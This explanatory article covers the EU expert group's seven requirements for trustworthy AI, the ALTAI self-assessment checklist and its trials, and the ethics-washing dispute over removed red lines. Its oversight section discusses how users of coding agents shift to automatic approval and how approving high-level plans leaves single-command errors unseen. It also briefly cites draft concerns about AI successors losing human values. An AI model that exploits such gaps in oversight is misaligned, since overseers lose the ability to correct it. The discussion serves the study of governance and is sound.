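# The EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI

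## What the seven requirements are and what each one asks

In April 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary code for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. Its seven central requirements cover human control over AI systems, technical soundness, data handling, openness about how a system works, fair treatment, effects on society and the environment, and accountability for the results.

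The Commission had invited applications in March 2018. It picked 52 people from nearly 500 applicants, drawing on academia, business and civil society, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). This High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had to write the ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations in its first year. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. The mandate ended in July 2020, when the group presented ALTAI, a checklist that turns the Guidelines into questions for self-assessment.

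The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December and drew more than 500 comments. The group delivered a revised text to the European Commission in March 2019, and the final version appeared on 8 April. The Commission's official page for the guidelines is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

The Guidelines are not legally binding, so the word "requirement" is a little misleading. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a European Commission communication published the same day, supported the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them, but stated that they create no new legal obligations. A company that ignores all seven may well still break older laws, such as those on data protection or product safety, that already cover some of the same issues. Parts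 of the list became binding only later, through the EU's AI Act of 2024.

### From rights to requirements

Trustworthy AI, as defined on the European Commission's page, is lawful, ethical and robust. This means that it complies with all applicable law, respects ethical principles and values, and is sound both technically and in its social setting. The expert group held that all three are necessary and that none is enough alone. For example, a credit-scoring system can obey the law and still treat applicants in a way most people would find wrong, and a well-intentioned medical system can harm patients because it is poorly engineered.

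The group set three conditions but gave guidance on only two. It presumed that developers and deployers (organisations that use AI in their work or offer services with it) obey the law, and it did not explain what that law requires. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the Freiburg think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) complained that the text does not improve legal certainty, because it does not help developers comply with the laws that apply to them.

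The requirements come third in a sequence of four steps. At the start are the fundamental rights in the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as dignity, individual freedom and equality. From these the group drew four ethical principles:

- respect for human autonomy: people keep full self-determination, and AI does not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate them;
- prevention of harm;
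- fairness: a just spread of benefits and costs, no unfair bias, and a way to obtain redress against decisions;
- explicability: open processes, a stated purpose, and decisions explained as far as possible.

The principles yield the seven requirements, and the requirements yield a list of questions for the team that builds or runs a system.

For example, the Charter protects human dignity and liberty. If every person has inherent worth and is free to run their own life, a machine should not take away their choices by coercion or deceit. This is the principle of respect for human autonomy. So general a principle is of little use to an engineer, so the group turned it into a condition on the system and the organisation around it. Users must be able to make informed choices, and somebody must be able to supervise the system and overrule it. The last step is a set of questions about who the human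 in control is, when that person can step in, and with what tools.

Each step is plausible, but none follows necessarily from the one before. The idea of dignity doesn't determine how much oversight a given system needs. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence traced a similar chain from dignity through autonomy to informed consent, then conceded that the relationship only appears to be linear.

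The draft had five principles and ten requirements. The fifth principle, "do good", dropped out, and most of the ten requirements merged in pairs.

| Requirement in the final text | Principle behind it | Requirements of the draft that it absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Robustness; safety |
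| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Explicability | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness; prevention of harm | None |
| Accountability | Fairness | Accountability |

The expert group said that the seven requirements are equally important and that the list is not exhaustive. How strictly they apply can still vary from case to case. In its communication, the European Commission gave the example that a program that might suggest an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

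### Human agency and oversight

This requirement has three parts. The first is that developers of a system that could damage fundamental rights should assess the danger before they develop it, and reduce or justify any remaining harm. The second is human agency, which means that people who use the system or are affected by its decisions should understand it well enough to make informed choices and challenge the results. The draft identified "nudging" as a risk here, meaning personalised services that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise have made. The third is human oversight, which is the responsibility of whoever is in charge of the system. The expert group distinguished three forms of it.

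- **Human-in-the-loop**: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this "is neither possible nor desirable".
- **Human-on-the-loop**: a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human-in-command**: a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. That includes deciding not to use it at all, or overriding what it decides.

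Oversight gives somebody the power to change what a system does, and is easy to confuse with accountability, which determines who answers for it.

Radiology offers an example of the closest form of human oversight. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten when they did, correcting several hundred readings. That success rate covers only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong reading from the tool, which is the failure a human in the loop is most prone to.

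The group attached a rule to the three forms of oversight: all other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensively its makers must test it and the more strictly they must govern it. The draft had tied this duty to how much autonomy the system was given. The new wording is better because more autonomy doesn't always mean less oversight. A controller that runs a greenhouse alone all year is highly autonomous but easy to switch off. Limited autonomy doesn't guarantee oversight either, since a system that needs approval for every step may still do things its supervisor cannot follow.

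AI agents make the rule harder to apply. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, studied millions of interactions with its products. In the longest Claude Code sessions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, users let the agent work for more than forty minutes. Experienced users shifted from checking each action to approving actions automatically. In the expert group's terms, they moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by changing a setting. They still paid attention, since they interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual.

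At that point, the user has less oversight than the interface suggests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The paper recommends measuring what overseers detect and how well they recover from errors, and giving little credit for the mere presence of an approval button. The Guidelines also treat the user, who has agency, separately from the overseer, who has control. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that with agents, one person is both, and has to prevent harm while trying to get work done.

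Under this rule, an agent that runs for forty minutes on automatic approval needs more testing and tighter governance than one whose every step a person checks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how people could exercise that governance before the agent acts, by specifying the task, and afterwards, by inspecting the result. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect to move in the same direction. One, from the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

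The rule does not specify how much extra testing makes up for less supervision, and Gasparotti and Hoffmann had already objected in 2019 that the text defines no appropriate level of human discretion. It also assumes that testing can replace supervision, which is reasonable for a machine with one job but much less so for an agent that meets a new task every day, most of which no tester foresaw. Supervision also has uses besides safety. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which agents that a person could steer during a task performed better than fully autonomous ones.

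### Technical robustness and safety

A robust system keeps working when something goes wrong, or at least fails without hurting anyone. The expert group asked for four things: resilience to attack, a fall-back plan together with general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility.

An attacker may target the training data, the model or the computers it runs on. The draft gives the example of an image recogniser that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich after small changes to some data values, a weakness an attacker could exploit. A fall-back plan might have the system switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stop and ask for a human operator. Accuracy means correct classifications and predictions, and where mistakes are unavoidable, users should know how likely they are. A reproducible system gives the same result under the same conditions, which the High-Level Expert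 Group on Artificial Intelligence admitted is hard to achieve in complex, opaque and partly random systems.

The robustness and privacy requirements protect different things, though people tend to confuse them because both cover data security and serve the prevention of harm. If someone feeds false sensor readings to a system that controls a pump, robustness has failed but no individual's privacy suffers. Privacy can also fail while a model is working perfectly, as when a shop's model correctly infers from purchases that a customer is gay.

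The required level of safety should match the size of the risk. Gasparotti and Hoffmann agreed, since a music recommender doesn't need to meet the same standards as an AI-controlled nuclear reactor. But the Guidelines outline no standards, and they thought this would encourage companies to play down their risks so as to meet minimal standards of their own making. The objection is a good one, because under a voluntary code the company itself judges how large the risk is.

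### Privacy and data governance

Privacy covers the whole life of a system and includes both the information users provide and what the system generates about them, such as how they responded to a recommendation. People should have full control over their own data, and nobody should use it to harm or discriminate against them. The second part, quality and integrity of data, requires an organisation to look for errors and biases before training, guard against malicious data, and document its data sets at each stage, including for systems it bought. The third, access to data, requires rules on who may see personal data and in what circumstances.

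A case from the draft shows why the group put privacy and data quality under one heading. Developers test a model on data they held back from training. If photographs of the same person end up in both sets, the test is invalid because the model has in effect seen the answers. To prevent this, developers must know which photographs show the same person, but careless anonymisation removes that information. The group proposed anonymising the photographs in a way that still lets developers keep each person's photographs in one set. This is sensible but takes some planning, since different people often handle anonymisation and dividing the data.

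### Transparency

Three things go under this name.

Traceability means that the organisation documents how it gathered and labelled the data, which algorithm it used, and what the system decided. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct how a decision came about, but the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence noted in the draft that it is not always possible to tell why.

Explainability means that when a system has "a significant impact on people's lives", those people should be able to find out why it reached its decisions. The explanation should suit their knowledge, so a patient and a regulator need different ones. The organisation should also be able to explain its own part, including how far the system shapes its decisions and why it deployed the system. The group acknowledged that a more explainable system may be less accurate and left developers to weigh the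 two.

Communication means that the organisation should tell people, without being asked, that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are. People should also be able to ask for a human instead where fundamental rights require it.

Many modern systems are black boxes, meaning even their developers can't say which combination of inputs produced a given output. The expert group did not forbid such systems, but wrote that they may need other measures, namely traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much is needed depends on the context and on how bad a wrong output would be. The group contrasted shopping recommendations with a system that evaluates whether an offender should get parole.

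If the parole system were a black box, the authority would have to log the inputs and the score, open the system to auditors, and tell the prisoner that a program took part and how often it is wrong. The prisoner would still not know why it gave him that score. The Guidelines do not settle whether that is acceptable for parole, but the phrase about fundamental rights leaves room to argue that it is not.

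Logs and audits also come under accountability, and readers confuse transparency and accountability more easily than any other two requirements. Transparency makes information available, while accountability obliges somebody to act on it. For example, a company could publish the complete record of a wrong decision without offering the victim anything.

### Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

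The first part of this requirement is avoiding unfair bias, which can enter through historical data, gaps in the data or the way programmers write the code. This part also covers deliberate exploitation, including of consumers' own biases, and unfair competition, such as collusion that makes prices uniform. The second part is accessibility, which means that people should be able to use a product or service whatever their age, gender or abilities, with particular attention to people with disabilities. The third part is participation, which means consulting those the system may affect, throughout its life and not just at launch.

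Data governance already covers biased data, but this requirement also covers unfair outcomes for groups of people, which can occur even when the data is accurate. For example, a firm might train a hiring model on records of its own past appointments. The records may be complete and free of error, and so satisfy data governance in the narrow sense. But if the firm used to pass over women, the model will learn to do so too.

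Gasparotti and Hoffmann found that the text does not define when a bias is "unfair" and that developers are unlikely to be able to involve everyone a system affects. The first weakness is more serious, because any system that selects people treats them differently, and the text relies only on the word "unfair" to distinguish selection from discrimination.

### Societal and environmental well-being

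The requirement of societal and environmental well-being extends beyond the people about whom a system decides, who are the concern of fairness, to people who never come near the system, future generations and other sentient beings. It was the only new heading in the final text. The December draft covered the environment mainly under the principles of doing good and avoiding harm, and mentioned it briefly in the requirement on safety.

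Sustainability covers the resources and energy that a system consumes, along with its supply chain. A footnote in the draft extends this to the mines that supply minerals for batteries. Social impact covers the effects of constant contact with AI on people, including how it can improve or weaken their social skills. For the last part, society and democracy, the group urged careful consideration of any use that involves elections, political decisions or how people form opinions.

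Societal and environmental well-being is the vaguest of the seven requirements. Gasparotti and Hoffmann tested it on a system that interviews job applicants in place of human resources managers and discriminates less than the managers did. The applicants benefit, but some of the managers lose their jobs, which the expert group's own questions treat as a risk to counteract. Gasparotti and Hoffmann could not tell from the text whether such a system increases societal well-being. It is hard to see how anyone could, because the requirement lists the interests at stake but gives no way to weigh them against each other.

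### Accountability

Accountability applies both before and after a system goes into use. Auditability means that internal and external auditors can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. The organisation need not publish its trade secrets, but outsiders should be able to audit any system that affects fundamental rights. Organisations should also identify, document and minimise harmful effects, and protect whistleblowers, trade unions and others who report them. When two requirements conflict, organisations should reason through the choice and take responsibility for it.

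The last element is redress. Someone treated unjustly by a system needs an accessible way to have it put right, and the appropriate remedy varies. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described a system that misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, which money can put right. For a person who has suffered discrimination, the group wrote, an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much as money.

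## Applying the requirements: the ALTAI checklist and conflicts between requirements

From 26 June to 1 December 2019, the expert group piloted the list of questions at the end of the Guidelines. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. They could fill in one of two questionnaires, for technical and non-technical people, or send in good practice through the AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The group also learned from fifty in-depth interviews with companies, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. On 17 July 2020, the group presented the final list, ALTAI, along with a web version that University College Cork had built.

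After the pilot, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations and cut back on adjectives open to interpretation, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Here are three of the questions in condensed form:

| Subject | Pilot list, 2019 | ALTAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do you have an adequate working definition of fairness? Is it commonly used? | Is your definition of fairness commonly used? Did you consult the affected communities about it? |
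| Trade-offs | Do you have a mechanism for identifying the interests at stake and the trade-offs between them? How do you decide? | Does your monitoring process include documenting conflicts between requirements and explaining your decisions? |
| Redress | Do you have an adequate set of mechanisms for redress after any harm? Do you tell people about them? | If the application can adversely affect individuals, does it have "redress by design"? |

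The final list improved on the pilot by dropping the word "adequate", since any team can call its own arrangements adequate, and by including consultation with communities about what counts as fair. But it reduced trade-offs from a separate heading to a sub-question and removed the question about telling people how to obtain redress.

### How the checklist works

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team of designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers, and the front-end staff who will work with the system. The suggested members do not include the people the system makes decisions about, although ALTAI has a separate question on involving stakeholders.

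The list has seven sections, one for each requirement. Researchers numbered 69 main questions for a 2021 trial, from five on transparency to 21 on technical robustness and safety. Many have sub-questions. In the web tool, questions on a white background are for describing the system, answers to blue questions contribute to recommendations, and questions in red text let the organisation rate its own compliance. A team may skip questions that do not apply to its system and add its own.

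At the end, the tool produces a list of recommendations and a chart with one axis for each requirement, showing how well the organisation thinks it has done. Only the organisation sees these results. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the seven requirements.

### An example: screening job applications

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen job applications. All figures in this example are invented. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%).

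Under fairness, the team has to say whether it considered how well the data represents different groups, whether it monitors the tool for bias, and whether people can report problems. It also has to say whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, and whether it has a metric for testing that definition.

The choice of definition matters a great deal here. If fairness means equal selection rates, the tool does badly, because a woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is only 0.6 times a man's. But fairness could also mean that equally qualified people have equal chances. Suppose that 400 of the men and 240 of the women are qualified, and that the tool shortlists 75% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. That produces the same 300 men and 180 women, and now the tool passes. (This assumes that the company is right about who is qualified. A company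 that undervalues women's experience would see the same numbers.)

The team could answer "yes" to all these questions under either definition. ALTAI covers whether a team chose a measure of fairness and tests for it, but sets no pass mark. By contrast, guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a test this tool would fail. In *Fairness*, its guidance on the use of AI, the Australian Government expects teams to plan how they will correct or safely disengage a system that misses its fairness thresholds. The expert group could have added a question about such a plan without setting one threshold for all of Europe.

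On oversight, the team states whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command, whether that person has had training, and whether a procedure exists for stopping the system safely. The company may well answer that a human is in the loop, because a recruiter approves every invitation to interview. But if the recruiter opens only the shortlisted applications, no human sees the other 1,520. Further questions about over-reliance and detecting adverse effects might reveal this if the team takes them seriously.

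The question on explanation is whether the team explained the system's decisions to its users. In hiring, the user is the recruiter. ALTAI calls a rejected applicant a "subject", and a different question covers whether subjects know that a decision came from an algorithm, but not whether they know the reason for it.

Redress by design means planning from the start how to detect and correct wrong decisions. The company could answer "yes" because a second recruiter rereads every contested application, or because it has an email address for complaints.

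### When requirements conflict

The company can't calculate the 18% unless it knows which applicants are women, so it has to collect personal data that it might otherwise do without. Fairness and privacy pull in different directions here, and the Guidelines have a procedure for such cases:

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
2. Acknowledge the conflict openly, and weigh the options by their risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
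3. Give reasons for the choice and document it, with a decision-maker who answers for it.
4. Keep the decision under review, and change the system where necessary.

The Guidelines state that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". They add that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything else.

The procedure works reasonably well for conflicts between accuracy and explainability. Suppose that 80% of the applicants an opaque model selects go on to do well in the job, against 77% for a simple points system (these figures are also invented). The opaque model would give the company three more good hires per hundred, but rejected applicants would lose the chance to see and contest the reason. The points system is the better choice, and the company could record why in a paragraph. With a tool that looks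 for tumours, the same three-point difference might mean missed cancers, so the opaque model could be the better choice. The patient would also be the one who both gains the accuracy and loses the explanation, so a doctor can ask patients which they prefer.

Predictive policing, the Guidelines' own example of a conflict, is much harder. Software that forecasts crime may help to reduce it, but through surveillance that intrudes on liberty and data protection. A police force can easily list the interests of likely burglary victims, of people in the streets where patrols will concentrate, and of anyone the software wrongly flags. It then has to decide how many burglaries must be prevented to justify a given number of searches of innocent people. The Guidelines state that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, but they give no way to compare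 the two. The force also weighs the interests itself, although it wants the software.

The procedure would still be useful, because a police force that had to justify scoring named individuals might settle for forecasts by street, and a written record would give a court or a journalist something to examine. But because the red lines were removed from the text, the rule against proceeding is the closest thing the Guidelines have to a prohibition, and each organisation applies it to itself.

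ALTAI weakened even that by leaving out the sentence about not proceeding, although its introduction to risk management repeats most of the Guidelines' passage on trade-offs. A team that works through that part of the checklist will learn that it should document its trade-offs, but not that it may have to stop.

### What happened when people used it

In an early Swedish trial, reported in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a research prototype that detects pedestrians and brakes the car, imagining that a supplier was developing it for a carmaker. Two of them drafted the answers, two more refined the draft with ethics in mind, and four colleagues from industry checked it. The team found most of the list applicable and thought that existing safety and security certification would satisfy much of it. They complained that the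 fairness section requires a definition without proposing any, and that much of the accountability section repeats earlier questions. They wanted separate versions for different stages of development, adaptations for different industries, and a clearer, less repetitive structure.

The team also set aside every question on societal and environmental well-being, which it considered too broad for a supplier, and the question on redress, because the driver remains responsible. The decision on redress is doubtful. The team's own analysis found that the main hazard was braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision, and the people in the car behind might well want redress. ALTAI is flexible enough to let a team drop an entire requirement, even though the expert group had called all seven equally important.

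*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) reports the most informative trial, an assessment of a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought off the shelf. The three researchers, from the institute SINTEF, had backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They practised on the section about human agency, discussed their difficulties, and then each completed the whole checklist alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee of the marketplace completed it together, producing a fourth assessment.

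The results differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's answers gave a score of zero, the other two got about 3, and the company got about 4. The company's high score is odd because its staff could not answer several questions about the recommender's internal workings. The web tool has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. Tokas and colleagues could not separate the effects of missing information, vague questions and real differences in values, and one case can't show how the checklist performs when documentation is complete. Still, the researchers had trained together and agreed on the scope beforehand, so ordinary users' scores may well differ even more.

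In both trials, some of ALTAI's questions needed an answer from another company. The supplier in the Swedish study left questions about informing drivers to the carmaker, while the Norwegian company couldn't answer questions that only its supplier could. Each section of ALTAI makes sense for an organisation that builds and runs its own system, but many organisations now buy theirs. The Norwegian company told the researchers that the analysis was "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality, because the questions seemed to be for firms that develop their own algorithms.

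The recommendations have also been a weak point. Tokas and colleagues found them relevant but generic, with no indication of which answer had triggered each one. One was to install a stop button, which is hard to interpret for an online shop. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a 2025 industrial trial, a mixed business and technical team got lower scores for human agency and societal well-being than for the other requirements, but the tool generated no recommendations for either.

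The same two requirements scored lowest in *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026), in which developers assessed their own system for estimating age from dental X-rays. Human agency and oversight scored 3.66, and the developers responded by adding a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect for human autonomy. The disclaimer gives nobody more control over the estimate. This small case shows that a team can respond to a low score without changing how anyone uses the system.

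### Objections to the checklist

One objection to ALTAI is that nobody outside the organisation checks the answers. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) reviewed how useful the tool was likely to be to industry and looked for lessons in ESG, which assesses companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Investors can at least read and compare ESG reports, whereas ALTAI results stay private unless the organisation releases them.

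Companies don't always rate themselves generously, though. The Norwegian company gave itself only about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, and it scored itself lower on accountability than two of the researchers did. But it took part anonymously, so it had little to lose from low scores. A company that wanted to show its chart to a customer would have more reason to be generous.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, tried to reduce the subjectivity with mathematics. They arranged ALTAI's requirements and their components as a network and calculated how trust spreads through it, using PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, and a related algorithm, TrustRank. This produces numbers, but somebody still has to decide which parts to link and which deserve trust at the outset, so the judgment happens at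 an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

Critics also object to the form of the answers. Most of the questions call for a yes or no, and a "yes" can cover anything from a thorough audit to a single meeting. Umeå University's *Abbreviated RAI Assessment*, a short list built around the same seven requirements, scores answers from 0 to 2. That helps a little, but without a threshold, a team still can't tell from the score when a system is too unfair to use, as the hiring example shows.

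A more serious fault is that ALTAI does not weight the requirements by risk. It applies the same questions to a shop's recommender and a tool for parole decisions, and its chart gives every requirement an equal axis. Tokas and colleagues proposed letting teams weight the requirements and give their reasons, since privacy may matter most in a hospital and human oversight in a system that informs major decisions. ALTAI also offers no guidance suited to how far an organisation has developed its work on AI ethics, a weakness that *E-LENS* (2025) cites from an earlier review.

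The expert group wrote in the Guidelines that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" but about continuously identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and involving stakeholders. It intended ALTAI to prompt reflection. DataEthics.eu, whose co-founder Gry Hasselbalch sat in the group, also stresses active engagement with its questions.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Tokas and colleagues found the discussion valuable even though they advised against treating the scores as measurements, and trainers can use the list without a score. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework from October, follows ALTAI's requirements and sorts the measures for meeting them into technical ones, organisational ones and those that are both, such as a safety policy with software controls to enforce it. But the expert group also gave the web tool a chart with scores, which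 encourages users to read the results in the way the group warned against. The reply also does not help the rejected job applicant, who cannot tell whether the company reflected or merely ticked the boxes. Outside checks with legal force came only with the AI Act.

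## The charge of ethics washing and the dispute over the word "trustworthy"

Some of the expert group's members complained from the start that nobody would enforce the Guidelines. The sharpest critic, University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the text in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* within a day of its publication. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* carries extracts in which he calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and describes the debate on ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. In the same article he also calls them the best text in the world on the subject, because the United States and China had nothing comparable.

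Both verdicts can be true, since the best text available may still delay a law. Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies join a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent regulation. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he extended the charge to the academic research that technology firms fund. The charge against the Guidelines rests on the claims that industry dominated the group, that it removed the binding content, and that a voluntary code delays law.

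### Who sat in the group

Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, according to Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, available in English from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. Lobby associations bring the industry total to 26. Klöver and Fanta counted ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four experts in ethics.

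The member list in the Guidelines broadly supports this, but it gives affiliations without grouping them into categories, so any count involves some judgment. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is listed under an investment firm but is better known for funding research on the long-term risks of AI. The figure of four ethicists seems slightly low, because the list includes at least five academics who work on the ethics of technology: Metzinger, Mark Coeckelbergh, Virginia Dignum, Luciano Floridi and Aimee van Wynsberghe. Affiliations can also understate a company's presence. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that the software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to a lobby association with a seat, and had the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. The list doesn't mention Ala-Pietilä's role at SAP.

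Twenty-six of the group's 52 members is half, so *Laying down the law on AI*, from the digital rights organisation Access Now, exaggerates slightly in calling it a majority. Access Now's policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, sat in the group. Half is still a lot for a body that had to write about ethics, and another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected that the group did not reflect its mandate.

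It is harder to say whether industry also controlled the text. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took the five principles in its draft from AI4People, an academic project that Floridi led and Dignum took part in. The group's few ethicists therefore supplied much of the starting framework. If industry dominated, it did so later, in deciding what the principles would rule out.

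### From red lines to critical concerns

A red line is a use of AI ruled out in all circumstances. The job of drafting some fell to Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out, among other things:

- research on autonomous weapons;
- citizen scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct;
- automated identification of people by their faces;
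- covert AI, meaning systems that hide the fact that they are machines.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Both accounts come from the losing side, although Metzinger and Pachl represented different organisations. Bergmann's part in the drafting also shows that people from industry did not all want the same thing.

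The published texts confirm the result but don't show who caused it. In the December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence already listed all four subjects as "critical concerns" and admitted that its members disagreed about how far each was a concern. The final text kept that label. It replaced the draft's statement that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring with a weaker rule that scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair.

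Other changes went the opposite way. The final text extends the concern about mass scoring from public authorities to private actors. A business lobby acting in its own interest would have been unlikely to make that change. The group also deleted a remark that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children.

"There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the procedure for trade-offs still treats human dignity as absolute and rules out a system with no ethically acceptable trade-off. But an absolute principle still has to be interpreted. Without a red line that prohibits a city from scoring its residents' behaviour, the officials who want the scores get to decide whether scoring violates dignity.

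Metzinger was more careful in his newspaper article. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a passage in which he praised the text's basis in European fundamental values and found the choice of principles "at least acceptable". He wrote that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. He had a point about the case studies as well, because the group had planned to include checklists for particular uses of AI in the final version but left them out.

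### The cut to long-term risks

The final text cuts a section on long-term risks to a short paragraph and a footnote, although Klöver and Fanta reported that only the footnote remained. The paragraph acknowledges that long-term concerns are conceivable and calls for regular assessments, since the impact could be high and developments are uncertain. The footnote lists possible examples, including artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness and superintelligence, and adds that many consider them unrealistic.

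The final text dropped the reasoning behind the concerns. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had explained that conscious machines might suffer on a large scale, and that an AI system able to build ever more powerful successors might lose human values even if its designers had carefully put them in. The draft called such scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. The final text does not call for such spending.

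Industry isn't solely to blame for this. The journalists Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They noted that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, but a scholar could consider superintelligence a distraction without having a commercial motive. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with late drafting, also failed to get that material into the final text.

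The episode also weakens the argument from numbers. If two academics could remove most of a section by threatening to leave, influence in the group depended on more than the number of seats. It probably also depended on how much the other members feared losing a signature, which would have given members who wanted to remove a passage an advantage over those who wanted to include one.

### Did voluntary ethics delay the law?

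The claim about delay is older than the Guidelines. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, described ethics as the new "industry self-regulation" and used the European Commission's plan for ethics guidelines as an example. The Commission had announced that the guidelines would build on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the Charter is already law, so Wagner wondered why the Commission did not just call for it to be applied to digital technology. He credits the phrase "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

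He worried that the rights would lose force when restated as ethical guidance. They would become what he calls potential rights, which nobody can enforce in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without specifying when they would come, so these potential rights would probably become binding only after many public violations. Anyone who wanted binding rights would therefore have a reason to hope that companies behaved badly.

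Access Now drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argued that lawmakers should find it easier to turn the four principles into regulation later because the principles rest on the Charter. Later events fit this view better. The Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, and the resulting AI Act prohibits some of the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list, including social scoring under certain conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Still, nobody can say whether the law would have come sooner without the Guidelines.

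Klöver and Fanta do report one direct delay. In November 2018 the group broke off its discussions on legislation because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready in time. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, stood to gain from the pause. But the delay was short, and the group still met the Commission's deadline for its second text, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, which it presented on 26 June 2019.

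The Guidelines themselves include a statement that they neither replace regulation nor aim to deter it. Such a disclaimer proves little, since lobbyists can use a text however they like. The June recommendations are better evidence. There were 33 of them, according to the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and several concerned prohibitions or limits:

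- a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, and restraint from disproportionate and mass surveillance, both listed in ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from an organisation that members of the group founded;
- a duty on deployers to disclose that a system is not human, according to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019);
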